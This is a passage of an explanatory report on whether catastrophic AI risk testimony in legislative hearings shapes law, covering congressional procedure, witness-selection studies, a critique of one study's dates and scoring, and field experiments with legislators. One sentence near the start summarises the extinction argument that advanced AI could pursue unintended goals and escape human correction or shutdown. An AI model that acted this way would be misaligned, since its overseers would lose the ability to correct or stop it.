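# Catastrophic AI risk claims in legislative hearings and their effect on policy

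## How legislative hearings work and what counts as influence

Catastrophic risk claims about artificial intelligence (AI) are claims that AI could cause mass death or very large-scale damage. Since 2023, researchers and the heads of AI companies have made such claims to legislators, often in hearings, which are formal committee sessions where invited witnesses make statements and answer members' questions. Whether this testimony changes the law depends partly on what witnesses say about AI and partly on how much influence witnesses have on legislation in general.

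The most extreme claim is that AI could cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity, leaving people alive but without control over their future. People who make this claim usually argue that companies could build systems more capable than people, that these systems could pursue goals nobody intended, and that people could lose the ability to correct them or switch them off. Other claims describe catastrophes short of extinction, often caused by misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to make a pandemic virus or attack power grids. Some speakers give a probability and a decade, while others say only that nobody can rule the outcome out. Critics dispute both the mechanisms and the estimates.

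### A bill's path through Congress

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 went from introduction to signature in under four months, so its stages are easy to follow. The act, which concerns AI but not extinction, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated images. It also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

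Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. Representative Maria Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, introduced this one in the House on January 22, 2025. The Speaker refers each new House bill to the committee that covers its subject, in this case the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Many bills get no further. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair decides which ones get a hearing or a vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

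A House Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on online harms on March 26. On April 8 the full committee met to mark up the Take It Down Act, which means to consider amendments and vote on sending the bill to the full House. Democrats tried and failed to attach a separate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, as Privacy Daily reported in *House Commerce Committee Passes Take It Down Act 49-1* (2025). The committee approved the Take It Down Act without amendment. The full House then passed it 409 to 2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*.

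Both chambers must pass the same text before it can go to the president, and the Senate had acted first. In February, senators took their own version, S. 146, out of committee and passed it without objection, according to the Congressional Record. President Trump signed the bill on May 19. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gave platforms one year to set up a removal process and made the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, responsible for enforcement.

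A bill that divides the parties is harder to pass. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes out of 100, and a presidential veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it.

Procedure does not require a hearing at any point, but the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (2006 edition) describes action without one as the exception. *Social scientists' testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016*, by Maher, Seguin and colleagues, collected the records of 91,809 hearings and found that roughly 34% debated specific bills, while the rest gathered information more generally. The Senate's "Oversight of AI" series, for example, addressed a theme rather than a specific bill. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) counts six hearings with 21 witnesses in that series in 2023 and 2024.

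### Who testifies, and what staff do

Witnesses can testify only if the committee invites them. Staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair usually sends the invitation. Committees generally try to include a range of views but may invite only witnesses who share one view, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). In both chambers, the minority party can insist on at least one day with witnesses of its own choosing. Senators rarely invoke this rule formally, and the parties tend to agree on the witness list between themselves. In the House, the majority still controls that day's scheduling and logistics (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

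At the March 26 hearing, three of the four witnesses came from organisations that work on child safety, sexual exploitation or family policy. The fourth, marked "(Minority)" on the staff list, was Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner whom the president had fired that month. Two weeks later, at the mark-up, Democrats proposed language to restore the two fired commissioners, but that also failed.

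Witnesses give both written and oral testimony. They typically file the written statement one to three days before the hearing. Committees seldom limit its length, so it can include data, citations and proposed legal wording. The oral statement is a short summary of it. Members then ask questions, in many committees for five minutes each, and can send more questions in writing afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service, Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of a public hearing within 21 business days. That requirement is a major reason scholars know much more about hearings than about other contact between experts and legislators.

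Staff do most of the behind-the-scenes work for hearings. Before a Senate hearing, they write the chair a memo covering the need for the hearing, possible witnesses, the expected outcome and "political considerations", according to the Congressional Research Service. They also prepare briefing books, opening statements and suggested questions, so members may be reading prepared text when they speak. Two days before a March 26 hearing, majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee told members in a memo, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2025), that the TAKE IT DOWN Act "would implement much-needed protections", and gave them five groups of questions to ask.

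Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year and have few specialist staff. Their committees often hear witnesses on a bill and vote on it in the same sitting, and many let any member of the public speak. In parliamentary systems such as Britain's, the government writes most of the bills that pass and normally has the votes to pass them. Select committees there take evidence for inquiries and publish recommendations. Ministers reply to these but need not follow them. A select committee witness is therefore trying to reach a minister indirectly, while a witness before the US Congress may be speaking to the person who will write the bill.

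Private briefings differ from all of these. An expert can request one without waiting for an invitation, and usually meets with staff and sometimes with a member. There is no audience or public transcript, so members can admit that they do not understand something, and experts can say how unsure they are without seeing it in a headline.

### Three theories of what hearings are for

Political scientists disagree about why committees hold hearings. In *From Debate to Statute*, Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026) describe three theories and work out what each predicts about the text of bills.

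The informational theory, which dates to Keith Krehbiel's 1991 work, holds that legislators know what outcomes they want but not which policies will produce them, so they let committees specialise and learn on everyone's behalf. If that is right, testimony should matter most where members know least. Bosley and colleagues expect its influence to appear in technical provisions, as specific numbers, thresholds and procedures, and to come mainly from recognised experts. Testimony should matter very little on questions of who gains and who loses, because members already have fixed views on those.

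David Mayhew's 1974 account starts from the premise that members of Congress want to be re-elected. On this position-taking theory, members use hearings to display positions they already hold, and a good witness supplies a quotable line in support. Binding provisions come out of bargaining between the parties, so testimony should have little effect on them. Its influence should appear in a bill's findings, statements of purpose and "sense of Congress" resolutions, which are not binding.

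The deliberation theory, which Bosley and colleagues take from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1996), treats a hearing as an exchange of reasons in which better arguments can win. Members would come to understand the problem differently and write their own provisions to fit, so they would rarely copy a speaker's wording. Several speakers would share the influence by building on one another, and witnesses would shape binding provisions through how they describe the problem and the kind of solution they propose.

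The theories predict that testimony about extinction risk would affect different parts of a bill. A committee seeking information would take a testing method from the witness, or a threshold for which systems to cover, and might have no use for the extinction claim itself. A committee taking a position would mention the danger in the bill's findings but leave its legal duties unchanged. A deliberating committee might change what the bill regulates, for example by covering the training of a model as well as its sale. Both the position-taking and deliberation theories predict that witnesses affect framing, the choice of which aspect of a problem to put first, so a bill that opens with a warning is consistent with either theory, and only its binding sections can be used to distinguish between them.

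Committees may also behave differently on different subjects. Irani, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates*, used language models to identify the arguments in 26 congressional hearings on abortion and 14 on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Democratic members argued the most in the abortion hearings, while witnesses argued the most in the GMO hearings. The researchers read this as a sign that members use hearings on technical subjects to get advice and hearings on heated subjects to make their own case. AI hearings could follow either pattern, and the pattern could change as the parties take positions.

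Even a single hearing usually mixes grandstanding with information-seeking. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme for rating speeches paragraph by paragraph. The scheme counts praise, denunciation, policy positions and questions meant only to embarrass a witness as grandstanding, and neutral description and requests for facts or expert opinion as information-seeking.

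### Policy uptake

Policy uptake means the steps by which a claim enters policy. Members first pay attention to the claim, for instance by holding a hearing, and then a member introduces a bill that responds to it. Next, a provision, meaning a specific duty, power or prohibition, survives mark-up and floor consideration, and the bill becomes law. Finally, an agency or a court enforces the law. For the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the enforcement stage began on May 19, 2026, a year after signature, when the deadline for platforms passed and the FTC (2026) began taking complaints about platforms without a removal process.

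A claim can succeed at one step and fail at the next because different people control the steps and want different things. Attention is easy to get, especially for alarming claims, and Senate committees sometimes invite celebrity witnesses to draw media coverage. A bill needs one willing sponsor. A provision is harder because somebody has to write down who must do what, by when, and what happens if they don't. "Platforms must remove the image within 48 hours" meets that standard, but a drafter starting from "AI could kill everyone" has to find the regulated party, the threshold and the penalty somewhere else. The bill then needs majorities in two chambers to become law, and an agency with the money and will to enforce it. The Kids Online Safety Act had attention and a sponsor, but it failed as an amendment at the April mark-up.

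The reason for supporting a rule can also change between the hearing and the vote. A legislator who hears a warning about extinction may vote for a reporting rule because of concerns about fraud, China, or child safety. If the rule becomes law, the extinction claim may have influenced it a lot or not at all.

### Why influence is hard to show

A witness has influence if the bill, or its fate, would have been different without the testimony. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and agreement between the testimony and the resulting law is weak evidence of influence.

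The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows why a hearing that precedes a law should not automatically count as an influence on it. *House Report 119-82* (2025), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's formal explanation of the bill, cites the March 26 hearing as evidence that victims lacked remedies and lists it as a hearing "used to develop or consider" the bill. A researcher who counted hearings that preceded laws would score this as a success for the witnesses. But the Senate had already passed its text in February, and at the mark-up the House chair, Brett Guthrie, wanted to keep that text so that the House could vote soon after Easter. The hearing may have strengthened support for the bill, but it did not change the wording.

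The most basic problem is that committees can choose witnesses who already agree with them, so a match between testimony and law may reflect the choice of witnesses rather than their influence. Irani and colleagues tested for this by measuring how closely members' arguments resembled those of the witnesses. In the abortion hearings, Republicans' arguments were closer to the witnesses' when Republicans held the majority, and so largely controlled the invitations, than when they were in the minority. They found no such pattern in the hearings on modified organisms. This is decent evidence that committees select sympathetic witnesses on at least one divisive subject, but the majority also picks the topic of each hearing, which could bring the arguments closer together whoever testifies.

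Events are another confounder because they influence both witnesses and members. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of congressional questions and answers, shows that the House Committee on Financial Services held more hearings, with more witnesses in each, around the financial crisis of 2007–2008. New banking rules followed, but the crisis would have produced demand for them whatever the witnesses said. The March 2025 staff memo also cites such an event, the spread of fake intimate images of the singer Taylor Swift, which drew 45 million views in less than a day in January 2024.

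Members and staff also assess proposals in informal briefings. An expert who persuades a staffer privately may appear in no record, and a witness who later repeats the point at a hearing may get the credit. Successful opposition is even harder to detect, because a bill that dies quietly leaves no new text to compare with testimony.

Researchers can get better evidence of influence by comparing a bill before and after a hearing and tracing the changes to what witnesses said, though this still shows only a correlation. Bosley and colleagues suggest looking for cases where House and Senate committees consider near-identical bills but hear different witnesses. If the bills then diverge in line with the testimony each committee heard, an outside event that affected both committees is a much less likely explanation, though each committee may still have chosen witnesses who supported changes it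 already favored.

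## Witness records and bill texts: does testimony reach the law?

Congress publishes the names of the people who testify, so researchers can describe in detail which experts committees choose to hear. They know much less about whether those experts change bills. The most detailed attempt to find out is a 2026 study of a nuclear waste bill. It credits witnesses with shaping the bill's text, but a committee had finished amending that text three months before they testified.

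### Whom committees invite

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) provides the largest count of witnesses, covering 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018. A quarter of them worked for federal agencies. About 8% came from universities and think tanks, slightly fewer than came from corporations. Ban, Park and You have since published a book on the subject, *Hearings on the Hill* (2025).

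Ban and colleagues also counted words in House transcripts from roughly 1997 to 2016 that tend to signal analysis, meaning statements about a policy that evidence could prove wrong. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, while private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap was small. Over the average witness's 1,923 words, a federal official used about 32 more of them than a private citizen did. A word count also doesn't distinguish good analysis from bad, so the measure may reflect speaking style as much as analytical content.

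Committees invite different people depending on whether they have a bill in front of them. At hearings without a bill, a larger share of the witnesses were federal officials, researchers and corporations. At hearings on a specific bill, committees called more witnesses from a wider range of groups, and labor unions, trade associations and membership organisations made up a larger share. Ban and colleagues think this reflects what the chair wants at each stage. A chair who has not yet committed to a text can use hearings to learn, while a chair with a bill to pass needs to know how the affected groups will react and wants help making the case for it. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred the chairs' motives from witness lists.

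If AI follows the same pattern, researchers who warn of catastrophe will find it easiest to be invited to testify when no bill has been drafted yet. Once members are debating thresholds and penalties, more of the witnesses will come from trade associations and other groups with a direct stake in the bill.

Committees still look for expertise once a bill exists. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning*, an article on environmental groups' testimony, describes a hearing on three conservation bills. Four of the six witnesses came from environmental organisations, including the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund International and the Wildlife Conservation Society, and two came from government. LegBranch sees this as a good sign that Congress can tell specialists from other groups when it writes laws. But specialists can also be interested parties. One of the four organisations, Safari Club International,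 represents hunters.

Party politics also affects who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, federal officials' share of witnesses at House committee hearings was 2.6 percentage points lower than under unified government. Researchers' share rose by about two points, from an average of 9.3%, and the share from within Congress rose by about one. The drop in officials was concentrated in subjects the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches. A professor may therefore be invited partly because the House majority wants an expert who does not work for the other party's president.

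Committees also need help finding experts. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies and put committees in touch with scientists, until a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995. The House committees on science and on energy and commerce had relied on the office most, requesting 55 reports between 1990 and 1995, while the small business committee requested one. After the office closed, the share of researchers among witnesses at the two committees fell by at least 24% relative to other committees. Ban and colleagues conclude that losing in-house experts made it harder to find outside ones. That conclusion rests on only two committees, and the same majority cut committee staff throughout the House at the same time. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that Congress replaces lost internal advice with more outside testimony.

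Congress now hears from far fewer witnesses of all kinds than it did in the 1970s. House witnesses peaked at 29,665 in the Congress of 1977–1979, and Senate witnesses at 17,027 in the Congress of 1973–1975. In the most recent years of the data, about a fifth as many people testified, although the records for 2017 and 2018 are incomplete. Ban and colleagues suggest several causes. A 1974 reform led to more House subcommittees, each of which could hold hearings, and a 1995 reform cut their number. Party leaders also took power and resources away from committee chairs, and members had to spend more time raising money. Experts may not have lost influence as a result, since they can also brief members and staff privately.

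### Academics and new issues

Academics do best when an issue is new to Congress. In *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Dye identified 22,747 witnesses who testified at hearings from 1969 to 2021 as researchers from universities with very high research activity. They appeared at 21% of hearings, where they made up an average of 18% of the witnesses.

To measure how new an issue was, Dye compared the summary of each hearing with summaries of earlier hearings on the same policy topic. The first measure counted words that had never appeared before ("blockchain" would once have counted in a hearing on finance). The second measured how often the summary's words had appeared in the past. The third used a language model to compare the summary's meaning with the average for that topic over the previous five Congresses, so that replacing "global warming" with "climate change" would not look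 like a new issue. By all three measures, academics made up a larger share of the witnesses when the subject was less familiar.

Dye reports that academics' share of witnesses is about six percentage points higher at a fairly unfamiliar hearing than at a fairly familiar one (one standard deviation above and below the average for difference in meaning). That estimate is probably too high for most committees, because Dye's plotted predictions are for the House science committee, and this kind of statistical model predicts bigger changes where academics are already common. Across all hearings, academics hold only about 4% of the seats (18% of the witnesses at 21% of the hearings). From that level, the same coefficient implies an increase of little more than one percentage point.

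Think tanks and federal agencies show the opposite pattern, with smaller shares at hearings on unfamiliar subjects. So committees faced with a new problem probably don't just call more experts of every kind. Dye attributes this to incentives. Universities reward original research whether or not a politician ever uses it, so some academics will already have studied a problem when Congress discovers it. Think tanks have to show donors that their work matters, and agencies have to satisfy the politicians who fund them, so both tend to wait until it is clear that an issue will last. Once think tanks and agencies have caught up, committees can get advice that is easier to read and closer to their own politics.

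The witness lists fit this explanation but do not test it directly. Chairs might also prefer professors early on because inviting one does not tie the committee to an interest group. Dye's results do support Ban and colleagues on one point, since the odds of a given seat going to an academic were about 30% lower at hearings on pending bills, even after accounting for how new the subject was. Dye's results also show a weakness in the earlier study, which grouped universities with think tanks even though their shares move in opposite directions as an issue matures.

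This evidence suggests that academics who warn about AI had their best chance of testifying when Congress first took up the subject. They will probably face more competition as agencies, think tanks and trade associations hire their own AI specialists.

### The nuclear waste bill

Bosley and colleagues tested whether committees use what they hear by comparing a bill's text before and after a hearing and looking for changes that matched the testimony. Their test case was H.R. 3053, the Nuclear Waste Policy Amendments Act of 2017, which had its hearing on September 26, 2017. The bill aimed to restart work on a permanent nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, and to allow temporary storage elsewhere.

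The method first uses software to split the transcript into speeches and list every difference between the two versions of the bill. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then groups the differences into meaningful changes and labels which speeches are relevant to each. For H.R. 3053, this produced nine changes and 112 speeches, by what the study counts as 14 witnesses. The model labeled 96 of the 1,008 possible pairs of a speech and a change as relevant.

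The model then gave each of these pairs separate scores from 0 to 3 for how early in the hearing the speaker raised the point, how much the speech added to what others had said, and how closely it matched the change in the bill. Multiplying the three scores gives an influence score between 0 and 27.

For example, the study credits David Victor, a professor who chaired a community panel at a closed nuclear plant in California, with warning that temporary storage could become permanent. It links this warning to a new ban on using the first temporary site before regulators had decided on Yucca Mountain. The model gave him 2 for timing, 3 for what he added and 2 for the match, for a total of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Katie Tubb, a policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, got the maximum of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 for an exception to that ban, which would allow storage once a decision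 was "imminent". Because the scores are multiplied, a zero on any scale makes the total zero.

Bosley and colleagues call 14 of the 96 pairs high-impact, but they define the term in two conflicting ways. One definition requires at least 2 on every scale, so the lowest qualifying score is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The other requires a total of 6. Only ten pairs reached 8, so four of the 14 qualify only under the looser definition.

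Of the 82 pairs with any match to the bill, the model classified 45 as framing matches, meaning that the speaker's description of the problem resembled the bill's approach. It found nearly copied wording in only one pair. All the matches involved technical provisions. Bosley and colleagues concluded that the case supports the informational and deliberation theories of hearings but not the position-taking theory.

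The dates rule out that conclusion. ProPublica's record of the bill shows that the House Energy and Commerce Committee marked it up on June 28, 2017, and voted 49 to 4 to advance the amended version. A letter from the committee in the Congressional Record (2018) gives the same date for the vote. The bill had been introduced only two days earlier, so the changes between the two versions date from June. The hearing came three months later. Its transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Examining America's Nuclear Waste Management and Storage* (2018), shows that one of that committee's subcommittees held it, not one of Energy and Commerce's. Bosley and colleagues name the right subcommittee in one passage and an Energy and Commerce subcommittee in others.

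The mistake about timing is easy to make because committees can take months to file the written report that accompanies a bill, and the amended text carries the date of that filing. The report in this case, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Nuclear Waste Policy Amendments Act of 2017* (2017), is dated October 19, though Bosley and colleagues give November 30. With either date, someone who compared only the dates of the two versions would think the hearing fell between them.

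At the hearing, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, told members that an amended version of the bill already existed, and called it slightly improved in some respects and worse in others. He then described its ban on moving fuel to a temporary site until regulators had decided on Yucca Mountain, which the study traces to the September testimony. At least some of the resemblance between the speeches and the bill therefore arose because witnesses had read the bill. The scoring method cannot detect this because it compares the timing of each speech only with other speeches at the same hearing. A witness could score a 3 for originality in September by being the first to mention a provision written in June.

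The study also misidentifies many of the speakers. According to the transcript, five witnesses testified, but the study counts 14, including members of Congress who were asking the questions, such as Gary Palmer and Darrell Issa. It lists Lyman as a representative from Michigan and, in one table, Tubb as an employee of a power company. It describes Anthony O'Donnell, a utility regulator from Maryland, as a Nevada official. It also reports that federal agencies exerted influence mainly through technical details, although none of the five witnesses came from a federal agency.

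Its account of the bill is no more reliable. The table compares this account with the amended text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3053* (2017).

| Provision | Bosley and colleagues' account | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| Exception to the ban on early storage | Applies if a repository decision is due within ten years | Applies if the energy secretary finds a decision "imminent", with no ten-year limit |
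| Notice to Congress of that finding | Within 30 days | Within seven days |
| Later reports to Congress | Every year | Every month |
| Two non-binding "sense of Congress" statements | Deleted | Both still in the table of contents |

These errors undermine the study's strongest examples. Tubb's top score rests partly on the claim that the bill adopted a ten-year limit from her testimony. The only case of nearly copied wording, attributed to O'Donnell, relies on a quotation that differs from the bill's clause on federal responsibility for waste. The language model may have fabricated these details, or the researchers may have introduced them when writing up the results.

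Bosley and colleagues say that their scores need validation, and they plan to compare them with the judgments of human experts. They present H.R. 3053 as a demonstration of a method and acknowledge that one bill cannot settle a debate about Congress. Even with the right dates, the bill would have been a poor test of the theories. The model classified none of the nine changes as political, so there was no way to see whether testimony matters more for technical provisions than for political ones. The method costs five to ten cents per hearing, so researchers could run it on thousands of bills, but they would produce false matches unless they checked when each committee actually voted.

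A better test for the same bill would compare the April 2017 draft and testimony with the June text, so that the testimony at least came before the text it might have influenced. An Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on the draft on April 26 (American Geosciences Institute, 2017). The subcommittee marked up the bill in mid-June, and the full committee did so two weeks later. Lyman said in September that his organisation had criticised the draft in testimony earlier that year.

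The effect of testimony would still be hard to separate from that of bargaining. Schneidmiller (2017) reported in *House Panel Advances Pro-Yucca Nuclear Waste Bill* that Democrats offered three amendments at the subcommittee session and withdrew them all so that the parties could keep negotiating over the wording. The bill never became law, and any change made to it after those talks could reflect the April witnesses, the negotiators or both.

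### Comparing states

In *Participation and argument in legislative debate on statewide smoking restrictions*, Apollonio, Lopipero and Bero (2007) coded testimony on bills to restrict indoor smoking in six US states. States where more people took part in the debate tended to pass stronger laws. The kind of ideological argument speakers used was not clearly related to the outcome.

For people deciding how to talk about AI risk, this is weak evidence that who turns up matters more than which argument they choose. Six states are too few to rule out other explanations, and the cause could run the other way, since a bill with a good chance of passing gives both supporters and opponents more reason to attend. *Evidence and argument in policymaking*, a related study of workplace smoking laws, notes that the public record could not establish cause and effect or show private conversations between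 legislators and advocates, and that states differ in their political culture, staffing and how often their legislatures meet.

### What legislators report

Asking legislators directly avoids the need to match speeches to bills. For *Hearing from all sides* (2015), Moreland-Russell, Barbero and colleagues surveyed 862 state legislators by phone between January and October 2012. *Legislative Decision-Making can be Influenced by Testimony*, the Brown School's summary of the article, reports that only 6% said testimony changes their vote. Most said it made them more aware of an issue or prompted further action, such as more research. They described knowledgeable, credible witnesses with unbiased information as the most influential.

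The 6% is a share of legislators, not of votes, and the other 94% do not necessarily ignore what they hear. Suppose a legislator first learns about a problem at a hearing, asks an aide to look into it and later votes for the bill. She could truthfully say that the testimony did not change her vote, because she had no position before the hearing. This is likely to be common on new subjects such as extinction risk from AI, where many legislators have not yet taken a side. In those cases, answers about awareness and research may be a better measure of testimony's influence than answers about votes.

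Self-reports can also be wrong in either direction. Legislators may not want to admit that a witness changed their mind, because it makes them look unprepared or easily led. They may also exaggerate how carefully they listen, since ignoring the public looks bad. The survey does show that most legislators think testimony has its effect well before the vote.

The results may not apply to Congress. State legislators often vote in committee soon after hearing testimony. In Congress, weeks or months can pass between a hearing and a vote, which gives staff, party leaders and lobbyists more time to influence members. A survey of members of Congress might therefore find even fewer who say testimony changes their vote.

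Legislators are clearer about what makes research useful to them. *Opportunities to improve policy dissemination by tailoring communication materials*, which also uses 2012 data on 862 state legislators, found that 61% gave high priority to research they could understand, and 61% to research that was unbiased. The paper also found that 58% considered it important that research be available when they had to decide, and 55% wanted it to be brief. These preferences concern research in general, and a legislator who asks for unbiased evidence may still favor evidence that supports her party.

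Interviews in California suggest that research is most likely to be used at the committee stage. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* drew on interviews with 24 people involved in state health policy, mostly staff and only three legislators. They said that non-partisan research was used mostly in policy committees and too little in the rest of the process.

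The interviews and the survey record what people believe influenced them. To measure the influence itself, researchers would have to give evidence to randomly chosen legislators, withhold it from the others, and compare what the two groups do.

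## Experiments that gave evidence to legislators

Several research teams have run this kind of test as a field experiment, on policymakers doing their ordinary jobs. The only known one about AI did not mention extinction in its messages. The others were about veterans' benefits, child and family policy, university funding and local taxes.

### Emails about AI

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct a research lab on AI governance at Purdue University, emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the US. They worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank and randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. The control message gave only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. Other messages presented AI through either a story or expert information with a fact sheet. Some stressed economic and geopolitical issues, such as growing competition between the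 US and China, while others stressed social and ethical ones, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than the control group, and expert information had about the same effect. The choice between economic and ethical themes made no difference in either party. The 30% is a relative increase, so the absolute change may have been small. If 10% of the control group had engaged, for example, 13% of the story group would have.

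None of the messages they describe used a catastrophic framing, although they open their article by asking whether AI will save the world or destroy it. The closest the emails came was describing a wrongful arrest and a contest with China. The experiment is good evidence that a story can get a legislator's attention as well as a fact sheet can, but it is not evidence about frightening stories.

Engagement was higher in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. The first result fits the pattern in congressional witness lists, where academics are best represented on unfamiliar subjects. But legislators know much more about AI now than they did in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and examines what makes a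 new issue partisan. A repeat of the experiment today might find larger differences between the parties.

Trials on other subjects suggest that the effect of a story depends on who tells it and what the researchers measure. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use. In the first two, legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender included a story about their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. But Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies, so a story that increases clicks could still reduce support for a policy.

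Clicks are a weak measure of influence. In the summer of 2020, researchers sent five science emails, many about the pandemic, to about 3,000 state legislators who worked on health and family issues. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* reports that 46% of the legislators never opened any of them. Engagement can also depend on things that have little to do with the quality of the evidence. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* reports that in four other trials, the two changes that most often helped were putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by their committee. How common a problem was in the legislator's state made little difference.

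### Briefings, messengers and bills

Cosponsoring a bill is a bigger commitment than clicking on a link because it publicly attaches the legislator's name to the bill. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, used cosponsorship to measure the effect of short briefings in an unnamed Southern state. He worked as an unpaid intern for the legislature's Veterans Caucus, an informal group of members interested in veterans' issues, and wrote one-page reports on 16 pending bills. He met once with each of 76 legislators to go through four of the bills, picked at random for that legislator. He could then compare how often the same legislators cosponsored bills they had discussed with him and bills they had not.

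Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills Zelizer briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. That is about one extra cosponsorship for every 19 times he briefed a legislator on a bill. He designed the meetings to provide information without pressure, and told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

The briefings did not always increase support. One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected only after the briefings. Legislators whom Zelizer had briefed on that bill were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it than those he had not, and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This is the closest any of these experiments came to testing the effect of bad news. But it concerns one bill, and Zelizer briefed an average of only 19 legislators per bill, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

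Information also spread between legislators. Members in this state shared offices, and their assistants sat in the same room. After repeating the experiment the next year, Zelizer estimated that briefing one legislator also made their office mate more likely to cosponsor, with an effect about 60% as large as that on the briefed legislator. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he warned that this effect would probably be much smaller on contested, prominent issues, where legislators already have better information.

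Who gives the briefing may matter too. In 2016, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, had two people give the same information to legislators in that state. One was a staffer for the Veterans Caucus. The other was a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and knew many of its members. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by an estimated 4.0 percentage points, while the advocate's lowered it by 1.2.

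Camp and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan staff may have more credibility than outside advocates. The idea is plausible, but this comparison supports it only weakly. The standard errors were 3.1 points for the staffer and 2.1 for the advocate, so neither effect is clearly different from zero, and the gap between them could be due to chance.

They also ran three experiments in a Northeastern state, where lobbyists for colleges and universities emailed research on higher-education funding to about 200 legislators at a time and asked for supportive tweets. The research had no detectable effect in any of the experiments. Very few legislators tweeted, and in the last experiment nobody in either group did. The experiments could therefore easily have missed a change in private opinion.

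If legislators do trust staff more, most people who warn about AI catastrophes are at a disadvantage. Researchers and campaigners come from outside the legislature, and many want a particular law. Company heads also have a commercial interest in the rules. A committee aide who made the same claim might have more effect.

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021) describes an experiment in building working relationships between researchers and congressional offices. Crowley, Scott and colleagues recruited 96 offices and 226 researchers and randomly assigned some of each to a programme on child and family policy. Programme staff first asked each office what it was working on and what evidence it needed. They then put together a small team of researchers with the right expertise, trained them to work with Congress, and arranged meetings. The offices could ask for fact sheets,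 briefings, testimony or help wording a bill. Control offices received only publicly available research materials.

Over the next six months, offices in the programme were 23% more likely than those in the control group to introduce a child or family bill that mentioned research. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce bills on the subject, so the programme seems to have changed the contents of bills without producing more of them. However, the researchers counted calls for new studies as well as references to existing ones, so a bill could qualify by asking an agency to look into a problem even if its other provisions ignored the evidence. Crowley and colleagues did not test whether the bills became better or more likely to pass.

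When surveyed, staff in the programme rated research 7% more highly than the control group did as a way of understanding issues. They did not rate it detectably higher as a direct basis for policy decisions, or as a way to argue for or against existing proposals. State legislators described the effect of testimony in much the same way in the 2012 phone survey, so a trial of extinction warnings that measured only votes could miss much of the warnings' effect.

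### Evidence that changed a policy

The strongest evidence that research can change what a government does comes from two experiments that Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran with Brazilian local governments, mostly with mayors (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). Brazilian mayors are executives who can adopt many policies on their own authority, so they have more direct power than almost any individual legislator.

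In the first experiment, which measured beliefs, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their municipality. They then offered them the results of a randomly chosen study of such a programme. Officials could pay for the results with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average gave up tickets worth about $36. Some officials received the results regardless of what they offered, so the researchers could also observe people with little interest in the evidence.

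After seeing a result, officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average, although roughly a quarter did not change theirs. They gave more weight to larger studies, but no more weight to studies from Jamaica or Colombia than to studies from the much richer United States. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favored results that confirmed what they already thought, though some of the researchers' estimates of this effect were imprecise. Because the officials answered within minutes, the experiment cannot show how long the changes lasted.

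The second experiment measured whether municipalities used a real policy. At a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on collecting more local tax. An instructor described letters that remind people to pay on time, presented estimates from several trials of how well they worked, showed a template, and gave the mayors a short written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent such reminders.

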